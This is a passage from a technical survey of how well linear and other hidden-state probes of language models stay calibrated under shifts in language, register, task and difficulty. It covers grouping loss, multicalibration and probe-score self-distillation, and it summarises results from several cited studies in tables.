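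The hidden states can also shift without any change in accuracy. Suppose a new prompt format or a new language adds the same vector δ to every hidden state. The probe's log-odds become

w · (h + δ) + b = (w · h + b) + w · δ

Every score then moves by the same constant, w · δ. The ranking stays the same, but the scale is wrong, and correcting for the base rate does not fix it. If the shift differs from answer to answer, the ranking usually gets worse too. A fall in AUROC too large to be noise therefore means something other than the base rate has changed.

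Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested several such changes separately on medical questions. They paired each exam question with one right and one wrong answer and asked four small language models whether each answer was correct. Half the answers in every test set were right, so the base rate could not change. They trained the probes on textbook-style questions. Rewriting the questions as patients' queries, clinical notes or casual messages lowered AUROC by about 0.10 on average, and moving to other medical specialties lowered it by about 0.03. Testing on two other collections of exam questions lowered it by 0.12 and 0.21. Converting questions from the harder collection to the original format showed that the difference in format did not explain the drop. The correction factor in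 all these tests is 1, but the raw scores were severely miscalibrated.

*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) applies the correction to a related problem, predicting early in a task whether an AI agent will succeed. It tests the predictors on new language models. Using each new model's true base rate, the correction cut the pooled calibration gap from 0.106 to 0.042 for a failure predictor, but only from 0.019 to 0.017 for a success predictor. Some models still had large gaps, including 0.14 for gpt-5-mini. The spread of the failure predictor's gaps across nine models was 0.158 both before and after the correction. For one further model, the success rate reached 100% in some test sets, which makes the odds ratio infinite and the correction meaningless.

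### Nineteen kinds of feature

A probe may transfer better if it reads something other than the raw hidden state. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, compared 19 kinds of probe input on five language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They used seven datasets covering three tasks: short factual answers, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice. For each dataset, they took about 1,000 answers, trained the probes on 80% and tested them on the rest.

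The table shows six of the inputs. The lookback ratio compares the model's attention to the prompt with its attention to its own output. Internal variance consists of two measures of how much the hidden states vary from layer to layer, plus the entropy of the output probabilities. The covariance determinant is one of those two layer measures used alone. The same-dataset columns average over all five models, but the transfer columns cover only Qwen3-8B, so small differences between the two sets of columns mean little.

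| Input to the linear probe | ECE, same dataset | AUROC, same dataset | AUROC, new dataset, same task | AUROC, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.227 | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Hidden state, last token and layer | 0.216 | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.208 | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.185 | 0.753 | 0.639 | 0.588 |
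| Internal variance | 0.154 | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Covariance determinant | 0.298 | 0.529 | 0.717 | 0.661 |

Hidden states and attention ranked answers best on familiar datasets. They kept most of that ability on new datasets with the same task but lost most of it on a new task. Internal variance started lower but barely declined, perhaps because a probe with three inputs can learn little that is specific to one dataset. Srey and colleagues attribute the covariance determinant's apparent improvement under transfer to instability. With a single input, the probe mainly learns whether high values mean right or wrong answers, and different training sets sometimes gave opposite directions.

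The ECEs are high even without transfer. Xi and colleagues' probe, fitted on about 10,000 questions, had an ECE of 0.015 on new TriviaQA answers, while none of the 19 inputs that Srey and colleagues tested averaged below 0.15. Test sets of about 200 answers inflate ECE somewhat, but the training procedure probably matters more. A probe with thousands of weights trained on about 800 answers can become far too confident, and Srey and colleagues chose when to stop training by AUROC, which is unaffected by the scale of the confidence scores. Under transfer, they found that AUROC and ECE did not always change together, and that some inputs with few numbers kept comparatively stable ECEs.

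Nonlinear probes helped with weak inputs but made little difference with hidden states or attention, and they generally did worse than linear probes on new datasets. Ranking became useful with 128 to 256 training examples and improved modestly with more. Good calibration seems to need much more data than that.

The labels had a large effect. On SciQ, a set of science questions, a grader based on word overlap with the reference answer agreed with a human 55% of the time, while a language model grader agreed 94% of the time. Probes trained on the language model's grades had the highest AUROCs. Bad labels can also harm calibration directly, because a probe trained on word-overlap grades can at best predict how likely an answer is to pass the word-overlap test.

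Prompt style also affected how well the probes worked. When Srey and colleagues asked models for one sentence of reasoning before a multiple-choice answer, the probes were generally worse at ranking answers than when the models answered directly, although the models' accuracy did not fall. Longer reasoning recovered part of the loss. On MATH-500, by contrast, reasoning made Gemma-3-12B more accurate and its errors easier to detect. A probe fitted under one prompt may therefore need rechecking when the prompt changes, even if the questions stay the same.

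In a harder test, the models wrote paragraphs about people, books, cities and other subjects, and the probes scored each factual claim. For Qwen3-8B, a probe trained on the last hidden state, using 256 claims about people, had an AUROC of 0.78 on similar claims and averaged 0.62 over eight other sets. Probes trained only on the seven short-answer datasets averaged up to 0.69, about the same as the entropy of the output probabilities (0.68), which needs no labels.

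In this test, 33% of Qwen3-8B's claims in the first set of biographies counted as correct, compared with 89% of its claims about books. This difference in base rates alone means that a score of 0.5 learned on the biographies should become 0.94 on the books. Part of the difference may come from the grading, because the grader checked the first set against reference texts and judged the others without them.

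### From trivia to other subjects

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested whether a probe that reads only the question can transfer. They took the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had generated anything, from six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their probe needs no iterative fitting. They averaged the hidden states for questions the model got right and for those it got wrong, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction w. The score is the position of a new hidden state along that direction:

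score = (h − m) · w / |w|

where m is the midpoint between the two averages. The score can be any number, positive or negative, so it is a ranking and not a probability.

They compared this probe with the models' stated confidence and with a classifier that used a separate text model's representation of the question to predict whether the answer would be correct. The probe and the classifier were both trained on TriviaQA. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

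| Test questions | Probe | Question classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

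On TriviaQA, the question classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, but on other subjects the probe usually did better. This suggests that the classifier relied more than the probe on the topics and wording of trivia questions, and that the hidden states also contained information about the model's own knowledge that carried over to other subjects.

The probe was close to guessing on GSM8K, but it did well on sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", so the problem was not mathematics as a whole. Success on a word problem depends on several steps that the model has not yet taken when the probe is applied to its hidden state. That can't fully explain the failure, because probes trained on GSM8K itself ranked its questions reasonably well. Directions learned from different small datasets were mostly at right angles to each other, so a probe trained on one dataset may detect almost none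 of the signal used by a probe trained on another.

The probe performed as well when trained on 2,560 TriviaQA questions as on all 48,540, and its AUROC on GSM8K stayed near 0.5 at every training size. Yang and colleagues similarly found that probes that predict expected accuracy transferred fairly well between datasets in the same domain, especially mathematics, but not consistently across domains.

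Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did not test calibration. Platt scaling on TriviaQA could turn their scores into probabilities, but differences in the base rate of correct answers would then make those probabilities miscalibrated on other questions, even where the ranking transfers. Accuracy on the city questions alone ranged from 46% to 80% across the six models.

### From one language to another

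Translation changes the wording of a question but keeps its content, so it makes a cleaner test. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, trained probes on answers in French and applied them, without adjustment, to the same questions in five other languages. Each probe takes a weighted average of all the layers and then works like an ordinary logistic probe. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on MKQA, a set of translated Google questions, with the probe at the last token of the answer. The final column gives the ECE of a probe trained in the test language.

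| Test language | Model's accuracy | AUROC | ECE | ECE, trained in test language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| English | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Spanish | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Polish | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Russian | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Japanese | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.10 |

The French probe ranked answers almost equally well in all five new languages, with AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.78. Its ECE stayed low in three of them but was very high in Spanish and Japanese. In Spanish, accuracy was 24% and ECE was 0.54, so the probe's scores probably averaged nearly 0.8.

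Kyriakou and colleagues trained probes in all six languages and compared every pair. They conclude that ranking depends on how closely related two languages are, while calibration depends on how similar the model's accuracy is in them, as the base-rate derivation would predict. The Spanish result doesn't fit this explanation. The model was almost equally accurate in French and Spanish, so the correction would lower a score of 0.50 only to 0.46. It was much less accurate in Russian than in French, yet the probe was well calibrated in Russian. A shift common to all the Spanish hidden states would produce this pattern of good ranking and poorly calibrated scores, but the researchers did not test for one.

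Placing the probe at the end of the question usually gave lower ECEs in new languages but also lower AUROCs. This position was not always safer, since an English probe there had an ECE of 0.65 on Llama's Japanese answers, compared with 0.14 for a Japanese probe. Accuracy did differ greatly in this case, at 38% in English and 14% in Japanese, but a base-rate correction would still leave a typical score on the Japanese answers at about 0.5.

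A probe can also rank answers poorly while its ECE looks acceptable. For Qwen3-8B, the French probe's AUROC on Japanese MKQA answers was 0.64, far below the 0.87 of a Japanese probe, but its ECE was only 0.16. The model got 12% of these questions right, so generally low scores were enough for a modest ECE. The Japanese figures are also the least reliable, because the language model that graded the answers agreed less well with native speakers in Japanese, mostly because it marked right answers wrong.

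### Training questions that are too easy

A probe needs wrong answers to learn from. If the language model gets every training question right, every label is 1, and the log loss is the average of −ln σ(w · h + b). Training can then bring the loss close to zero by increasing b, whatever the weights w are, which produces a probe that scores every answer near 1. A few errors help, but they provide little evidence about what wrong answers look like.

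Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, argue that this problem will grow as models solve more of the available test sets. Writing new questions is expensive (GPQA cost about $120,000), and the questions may not stay hard for long. The best models' accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, rose from below 10% to over 60% within a year of its release.

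Their proposal is to damage a copy of the language model so that it makes errors on easy questions. They fit a probe on the damaged copy's hidden states and grades, then apply it to the original model, whose answers do not change. They tried two kinds of damage:

- Dropout randomly sets some of the numbers in the model's attention layers to zero.
- Unlearning trains the model in reverse on a set of science questions, so that it becomes worse at them.

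The amount of damage must be chosen carefully, because too much would make the copy's hidden states unlike the original's. Hager and colleagues assumed that no hard questions were available for tuning, so they chose the amount that gave the most varied probe scores on easy questions.

The training set had 1,000 easy science and common-sense questions, on which all three models scored above 90%. The tests were GPQA and the science questions in MMLU-Pro, both hard for models of this size. The table shows probes placed after the answer. Each cell lists results for the probes from the undamaged model, unlearning and dropout, in that order. The last column gives the Brier score for always predicting the model's accuracy on the test, calculated from the reported accuracies.

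| Test and model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier | Brier, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Llama 8B | 0.247 | 0.551 / 0.306 / 0.179 | 0.685 / 0.532 / 0.624 | 0.494 / 0.320 / 0.227 | 0.186 |
| GPQA, Phi-4 | 0.551 | 0.399 / 0.294 / 0.237 | 0.591 / 0.582 / 0.574 | 0.396 / 0.323 / 0.292 | 0.247 |
| GPQA, Gemma 12B | 0.323 | 0.610 / 0.324 / 0.533 | 0.486 / 0.417 / 0.529 | 0.598 / 0.330 / 0.531 | 0.219 |
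| MMLU-Pro, Llama 8B | 0.366 | 0.455 / 0.212 / 0.100 | 0.741 / 0.631 / 0.708 | 0.423 / 0.281 / 0.219 | 0.232 |
| MMLU-Pro, Phi-4 | 0.680 | 0.261 / 0.144 / 0.086 | 0.683 / 0.719 / 0.655 | 0.265 / 0.206 / 0.206 | 0.218 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 12B | 0.526 | 0.406 / 0.176 / 0.274 | 0.732 / 0.676 / 0.694 | 0.387 / 0.269 / 0.301 | 0.249 |

Both kinds of damage, dropout and unlearning, lowered ECE and the Brier score in all six rows. When probes placed before the answer are included, dropout improved the Brier score in 11 of 12 comparisons and unlearning in 10. AUROC, which measures ranking, mostly did not improve. It fell in six of the 12 comparisons with dropout and in eight with unlearning.

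Neither method beat a constant score equal to the model's accuracy, except on MMLU-Pro for Llama and Phi-4. The comparison is not fair in the situation Hager and colleagues have in mind, because someone using the method would not know that accuracy in advance. But anyone who could grade even a small sample of hard answers would often do better with the constant.

A lower base rate of correct answers in training would explain why the confidence scores were better scaled but no better ranked. The damaged copy makes more errors, so a probe trained on it predicts more errors. That was a mistake on ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, where Phi-4 got 98% right. Its dropout probe after the answer had an ECE of 0.181, compared with 0.008 for the ordinary probe. The unlearning probe was better calibrated than the dropout probe, with an ECE of 0.014.

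The kind of error in the training data seems to matter as well as the number, so a lower base rate can't be the whole explanation. Hager and colleagues also tried to create uncertainty with ambiguous or unanswerable questions, which models get wrong too, but probes trained on these questions did not detect the models' errors on hard questions. Damaging later layers also worked less well than damaging earlier ones.

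## Calibrated on average, but for which errors?

A probe that is calibrated overall can be miscalibrated on part of the pool it scores, even if the questions never change. In the earlier example of 100 answers scored 0.7, half were about capital cities, where accuracy was 90%, and half were about dates, where it was 50%. The score was calibrated overall but 20 percentage points too low for capitals and 20 points too high for dates. Platt scaling and isotonic regression can't fix this, because they use only the score and so give all 100 answers the same new value.

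### Grouping loss

The error that remains in this example is known as grouping loss. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, describe how it fits into the Brier score:

Brier = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

For an answer with score s, let c be the average accuracy of all answers with that score, and let q be the true probability that this particular answer is right. Calibration loss is the average of (s − c)², grouping loss is the average of (c − q)², and irreducible loss is the average of q(1 − q).

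If q is 0.9 for every capital and 0.5 for every date, calibration loss is 0, grouping loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and irreducible loss is (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17. These add up to a Brier score of 0.21. A probe that gave capitals 0.9 and dates 0.5 would have a Brier score of 0.17, and the 0.04 reduction would count as resolution in Murphy's decomposition.

Grouping loss is hard to measure because nobody can observe q for a single answer. But any split of equally scored answers into groups gives a lower bound, the variance of the groups' accuracies. Here, splitting by topic gives a bound of 0.04, and splitting the dates into famous and obscure ones might raise it. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also subtract the part of the apparent loss that comes from binning, since answers scored 0.71 and 0.79 should differ in accuracy even though they share a bin. With this estimator, they found grouping loss in pretrained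 vision and language networks, notably when the test data differed from the training data.

The value of q depends on the available information. Before a model answers, q is its expected accuracy on the question. Once it has written "York", the answer is wrong and q is 0. For a calibrated probe that reads finished answers, all of the Brier score is therefore grouping loss in principle, but no real probe could remove all of it. A more practical standard is calibration within groups that someone can identify before the answers are graded.

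### Calibration within chosen groups

Multicalibration is the requirement that a score be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, where the groups may overlap. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) motivates it with an example much like the one above: a perfectly calibrated score could be overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about state capitals. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, measure the error within a group g as

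K(g) = Σ P(score = v | g) · (v − accuracy in g at score v)²

A score is approximately multicalibrated if K(g) is at most α/P(g) for every group g, where α is a chosen tolerance and P(g) is the group's share of all answers. The limit is therefore higher for rarer groups. For the dates, K is 0.04 and P is 0.5, so the score passes only if α is at least 0.02.

A simple algorithm can correct a score that fails. It finds the group g and score value v with the largest P(score = v and g) · (v − accuracy)², replaces the score there with the observed accuracy, and repeats until every group passes. If the accuracies are exact, each step lowers the Brier score by that quantity. In the example, correcting the capitals lowers it by 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, and correcting the dates lowers it by another 0.02.

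Fedorova and colleagues found a real case that closely resembles the invented one. They had already calibrated a confidence score for Qwen3-8B's answers within topics. Among computer-security answers with scores from 0.7 to 0.8, mean confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, so the score looks well calibrated. But when the model's reasoning included several plausible answers, accuracy was only 50.0%, at a mean confidence of 75.6%. For the remaining answers, accuracy was 90.6% at almost the same confidence.

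That result covers one topic and one range of scores, and was presumably picked because it is striking. The broader result is more modest, with a Brier score 4.5% to 15.0% lower on four question sets than with calibration by topic alone, after adding groups based on whether the reasoning expresses doubt, revises an earlier claim, or has other such features. The method can start from any score, so it could also correct a probe's scores.

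*Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) automatically finds groups of questions with similar over- or underconfidence by applying a decision tree to a language model's top-layer representation of each question. It then fits a separate isotonic regression for each group. Ordinary recalibration lowered the Brier score but did not reliably reduce grouping loss, while the separate regressions brought the groups closer to the diagonal of the reliability diagram.

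More groups require more graded answers. Fifty groups and ten score bins make 500 combinations. With 50 answers in each, an estimated accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, so a correction based on it could easily replace a good score with a noisy one.

Calibration can't be tested on wrong answers alone, because their accuracy is 0 by definition and any score above 0 looks overconfident. In the example, all 30 wrong answers have a score of 0.7, so a cutoff of 0.5 would miss every one of them, but this would also happen if every answer really had a 70% chance of being right. A high miss rate among errors can mean that the score ranks answers poorly or that the cutoff is too low for the purpose, but it is not in itself miscalibration. The same applies to any subset of errors, so a test of calibration on arithmetic has to include all the answers that involve arithmetic,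 both right and wrong.

### Calibration on four sets of factual questions

Xi and colleagues tested their probes on two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of four sets, ten times per question. The probes' training data came only from TriviaQA. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

| Questions | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
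|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.729 | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.825 | 0.948 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.267 | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.812 | 0.913 |
| NQ-open | 0.440 | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.705 | 0.826 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 0.066 | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.627 | 0.705 |

Across both models, the probe's ECE was 5 to 38 times lower than that of stated confidence. The probe's training on labels doesn't fully explain this gap. After isotonic regression fitted on TriviaQA, stated confidence matched the probe's ECE on that dataset, but its ECE averaged 0.274 on the other three, compared with 0.062 for the probe in the same evaluation.

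Accuracy on EntityQuestions was 46 percentage points lower than on TriviaQA, yet the probe's ECE stayed the same, so its scores must have fallen along with accuracy. The base-rate correction would have made them much too low, cutting a score of 0.5 to about 0.12. Apparently, EntityQuestions has more questions of the kind that Qwen3-14B can't answer, and the probe gave them low scores.

Even on TriviaQA, where the probe's overall ECE was low, its errors were larger for some groups of questions. Xi and colleagues grouped the 1,000 questions by the difference between the probe's average score for each question and the answer frequency, which measures how often the model's sampled answers agree. This grouping doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

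| Probe score relative to answer frequency | Questions | Accuracy | Probe score minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much lower | 23 | 0.635 | −0.165 |
| Lower | 86 | 0.700 | −0.123 |
| About equal | 579 | 0.739 | −0.003 |
| Higher | 178 | 0.610 | +0.052 |
| Much higher | 134 | 0.766 | +0.078 |

The errors in the last column almost cancel out, averaging +0.004 when weighted by group size. In all four groups where the estimates differed, accuracy was between them, so answer frequency contains some information about accuracy that the probe's score does not. But the probe was closer to accuracy in three of these four groups, including the two largest. Where the probe's score was much higher than the answer frequency, it was 0.078 too high, while the answer frequency was 0.381 too low.

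### Hard questions and wrong answers

A probe can do well on all of these metrics even if it can't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each, getting the easy one right nine times and the hard one right once. A probe gives 0.9 to every answer to the easy question and 0.1 to every answer to the hard one. Its ECE is zero. Of the 100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right one scores higher in 81, 18 are ties, and one is reversed, so AUROC is 0.90, counting each tie as half.

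Within-question AUROC tests for this by comparing only right and wrong answers to the same question. The probe in the example would score 0.5, the same as guessing. The table shows Xi and colleagues' results for the probe and for answer frequency, measured here as the share of a question's ten samples that give the same answer as the sample being scored.

| Questions | Qwen3-14B, probe | Qwen3-14B, answer frequency | Ministral-3-8B, probe | Ministral-3-8B, answer frequency |
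|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.743 | 0.706 | 0.723 | 0.773 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.700 | 0.683 | 0.672 | 0.704 |
| NQ-open | 0.587 | 0.610 | 0.587 | 0.630 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 0.561 | 0.512 | 0.555 | 0.533 |
| All four | 0.650 | 0.637 | 0.637 | 0.669 |

The probe did better than chance, but much worse than its overall AUROC of 0.948 on TriviaQA would suggest. For 734 of the 1,000 TriviaQA questions, Qwen3-14B's ten answers were all right or all wrong. A single score per question is enough to separate the right answers from the wrong ones in that group.

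The weakness matters when someone uses the probe to choose an answer. With 32 samples per TriviaQA question from Qwen3-14B, choosing the answer the probe scored highest gave an accuracy of 77.8%, and choosing the most common answer (majority voting) gave 77.1%. A perfect selector would have reached 87.9%, because at least one of the 32 answers was right for that share of the questions. Over the eight combinations of model and question set, the probe beat majority voting by at most 0.9 percentage points and lost by up to 3.4, and changing the layer hardly helped.

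*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) notes that few studies predicting a model's success from its hidden states control for the difficulty of the problem. Comparing answers to the same question controls for difficulty, but a probe may still tell them apart by something other than correctness. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests a probe partway through the reasoning of models that run the same layers repeatedly. Given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of pairs. In a second set of 237 pairs, the wrong attempt usually stated its answer earlier. The probe chose correctly in 76% of the pairs where it did, but in only 52% of the others. The probe may mostly have detected whether the model had already settled on an answer.

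### Mistakes that a model repeats

Xi and colleagues also fitted a probe on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, whose options they could reorder without changing the question. Qwen3-14B answered each of 1,502 test questions in four orders, five times per order. The table groups the questions by whether the model's most common answer stayed the same across the orders.

| Most common answer | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Mean probe score |
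|---|---|---|---|
| Same in every order, right | 0.987 | 0.938 | 0.909 |
| Depends on the order | 0.420 | 0.848 | 0.573 |
| Same in every order, wrong | 0.044 | 0.889 | 0.674 |

The probe's ECE on the whole test was 0.030, but its average score was 15 percentage points too high on questions where the answer depended on the order. Anyone can identify these questions without an answer key, so this gap is real miscalibration within a group, though much milder than that of stated confidence.

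The last row includes only questions that the model got wrong. Its low accuracy follows from how the researchers chose the questions, so the gap between 0.674 and 0.044 doesn't measure miscalibration. Comparing it with the other rows is more informative. On average, the probe scored repeated wrong answers lower than repeated right ones, but higher than answers that changed with the order, even though those were right almost ten times as often. Xi and colleagues conclude that the probe doesn't detect confident misconceptions. It does respond to them, but too weakly to be useful as a warning, since a score of 0.67 still means "probably right".

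### Probe scores as training labels

Users of a text-only service can't run a probe, so Xi and colleagues tried to teach the model to state the probe's score itself. They sampled 20 answers to each TriviaQA training question and replaced every stated confidence, including any in the reasoning, with the probe's score. For example, the wrong answer "York, 85" became "York, 66". A second language model filtered out examples whose wording no longer matched the number. The researchers then fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-14B on 10,000 of the remaining examples. They call the method self-distillation because the model learns from a signal in the hidden states of the same model family.

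An alternative label is sampled accuracy, the share of the 20 answers that are right. It estimates a question's expected accuracy better than probe scores do. With ten samples, its typical error was 0.077, compared with 0.187 for the average of ten probe scores. Yet training on probe scores produced better-calibrated stated confidence. On TriviaQA, the model trained on probe scores had an ECE of 0.024, compared with 0.096 for the model trained on sampled accuracy. On the other three sets, their average ECEs were 0.113 and 0.228, respectively. The original model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.178 on TriviaQA and 0.542 on the others.

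To find out why, Xi and colleagues separated the order of the labels from their values. They ranked the training examples by one kind of label, then assigned the other kind's values in that order, from lowest to highest.

| Order of examples from | Values from | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled accuracy | Sampled accuracy | 0.096 | 0.228 | 0.745 |
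| Sampled accuracy | Probe | 0.047 | 0.233 | 0.751 |
| Probe | Sampled accuracy | 0.075 | 0.145 | 0.759 |
| Probe | Probe | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |

The probe's less extreme values lowered ECE only on TriviaQA when the order came from sampled accuracy. They also lowered ECE on the other sets, from 0.145 to 0.113, when the order came from the probe. But the probe's order accounted for most of the improvement on new question sets. About 92% of the gain in Brier score from the probe's order came from questions that the trained models almost never answered correctly. On those questions, average stated confidence was 0.29 for the model trained on sampled accuracy and 0.18 for the model trained with only the probe's order.

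Xi and colleagues suggest that probe scores are easier to learn than sampled accuracy. A probe score is a function of the hidden state, so a related model can learn to reproduce it from the question and reasoning. Sampled accuracy also varies for reasons the hidden state doesn't capture, and the model can only memorise that variation question by question. Models trained with the probe's order reproduced their own training labels more closely (correlations of 0.90 and 0.92, against 0.86 and 0.87). The researchers say this result fits their explanation but does not prove it, and they ran the experiment only on Qwen.

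Another variant labelled all 20 answers to a question with the probe's average score for them. This lowered the ECE on the other three sets from 0.113 to 0.099 for Qwen and from 0.140 to 0.089 for Ministral. Training on the differences between scores for the same question evidently did not improve calibration, which fits the low within-question AUROC. The probe itself had an ECE of 0.062 on those sets, lower than either of the Qwen models trained on its scores.

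### From trivia to MATH-500

The probe's calibration did not carry over from factual questions to mathematics. Xi and colleagues applied Qwen3-14B's TriviaQA probe unchanged to MATH-500, where the model got 94.4% of the scored answers right. The probe separated right answers from wrong ones far better than the model's stated confidence did (AUROC 0.864 versus 0.638), but its calibration error was much larger (ECE 0.398 versus 0.045).

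Stated confidence has a Brier score of 0.052, but that is practically the same as the 0.053 from a constant score of 0.944.

A change in the base rate can't fully explain the probe's failure. If right and wrong answers had each kept their usual scores, the higher share of right answers would have raised the average score above its TriviaQA level of about 0.73. Instead, the average fell to roughly 0.55, so the hidden states of mathematical answers must differ in some way that lowers the scores. Because the probe still ranked answers well, Platt scaling on a few graded mathematics problems would probably correct most of the error.

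The model trained to state the probe's scores did not have this problem. Its stated confidence on MATH-500 had an AUROC of 0.872 and an ECE of 0.053, even though its training examples were all trivia. But its accuracy was 90.4%, so the low ECE is again weak evidence of calibration.

### Failures in long mathematical reasoning

A model may get a difficult mathematics problem wrong because the problem is beyond it, because it made one fatal mistake, or because it was unlucky. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested whether a calibrated probe detects some of these failures more readily than others. They used the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and about 36,000 problems, with four attempts for most problems.

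To classify a failed attempt, they cut its reasoning at many points and had the model continue from each point 8 or 16 times. This gives a success rate r_t for each point t. They then took the best success rate from that point onward:

V_t = the largest r_u over all tested points u ≥ t

V_t never rises as the reasoning proceeds. The attempt counts as unrecoverable from the first point at which V_t is 0.1 or less. Suppose the success rates at five points are 0.5, 0, 0.4, 0 and 0. V is then 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0 and 0. The zero at the second point doesn't count as fatal, because the model could still succeed from the third. The fatal step, which might be a sign error, comes just before the fourth point.

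Subhnil and colleagues call a failure with such a step a PIT; "derailed" is a plainer name. A capability gap is a failure that was unrecoverable from the start. A near miss is a failure that stayed recoverable at every tested point, so another attempt could have succeeded.

The probe was a small transformer trained only on whether final answers were right. It was well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.014 for the 4B model and 0.024 for the 8B model before any recalibration. A failed attempt counted as missed if its score at the last step was 0.5 or higher.

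| Kind of failure | Share of failures, 8B | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 53% | 72% | 80% |
| Derailed | 38% | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 9% | 49% | 47% |

These miss rates are compatible with good calibration. About 83% of the 8B model's attempts were right, so a constant score of 0.83 would be calibrated but miss every failure. The cutoff of 0.5 is very lenient for such an accurate model. Even if every right answer passed, about 14% of the passing answers would be wrong, compared with 17% of all answers. A user who wanted to catch most errors would need a much higher cutoff and would have to check more right answers.

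For the 8B model, a random derailed attempt scored higher than a random near miss 76% of the time. Difficulty doesn't explain this, since even among problems with a best success rate above 75% at the start, the probe missed 82% of derailed attempts and 48% of near misses. After controlling for that rate, the length of the reasoning, the position of the answer and the problem's difficulty rating, a gap of 12.5 percentage points remained (95% interval 10.4 to 14.3). For the 4B model the gap was only 3.7 points, below the 8 points the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect that would count.

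One plausible reason is that a near miss ends with the outcome still open, while a derailed attempt has settled on a path that almost always leads to a wrong answer. If the probe partly measures how settled the model is, it would score derailed attempts higher. This would also fit the high scores that repeated wrong answers get on MMLU, but neither experiment tests the explanation directly.

Another probe on the same hidden states reversed the order. For failed attempts, Subhnil and colleagues trained it on the success rates at each point instead of the final grade. It scored a derailed attempt above a near miss only 40% of the time at 8B and 36% at 4B. The new labels favour the reversed order because near misses, by definition, still have a success rate above 0.1 at the last tested point and derailed attempts do not. But the probes also differed in how they combined the steps and in their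 training schedules, so the labels may not be the only cause. In any case, the hidden states alone don't determine which kind of failure gets the higher score. The new probe was also slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones overall, by about 0.025 in AUROC.

Much of what the original probe detected was also visible in the text. On the 8B model, a classifier using eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often it contains checking or backtracking, had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.81 for the probe. The difference was statistically clear but smaller than the 0.05 the researchers had required in advance. They didn't measure the text classifier's miss rates for each kind of failure, so the classifier might have the same blind spot for derailed attempts.

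The probe's score also hardly changed at the fatal step itself. For the 8B model, it was 0.035 lower at that step than elsewhere in the same attempt, but only 0.005 lower than at other steps in similar positions. Probes trained specifically to find the fatal step in the 4B model's attempts came within two steps of it 46% of the time, compared with 47% for a rule that used only the length of the reasoning.

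Two technical problems may have hidden part of the signal. First, the labels are noisy because they depend on a small number of continuations. When the researchers relabelled 815 derailed attempts using different numbers of continuations, 84 changed to another kind of failure. Second, because of an indexing error, the hidden state recorded for the last step came from an earlier step in about half of the attempts. The probe may therefore sometimes have scored an attempt before a late fatal mistake occurred.

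## Why internal and stated confidence differ

Qwen3-14B stated a confidence of 85 in its wrong answer "York", while the probe gave that answer 0.665. Gaps like this may arise because the hidden states contain a good estimate of whether the answer is right, but the model does not use it when it writes a number. Or the number may measure something else, such as the model's tendency to commit to its answer.

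If the model fails to report its internal confidence, its hidden states should predict errors better than its stated confidence does. If stated confidence measures commitment to an answer, it should predict what the model later does with that answer, such as withdrawing it, better than it predicts errors. Both explanations could be true.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

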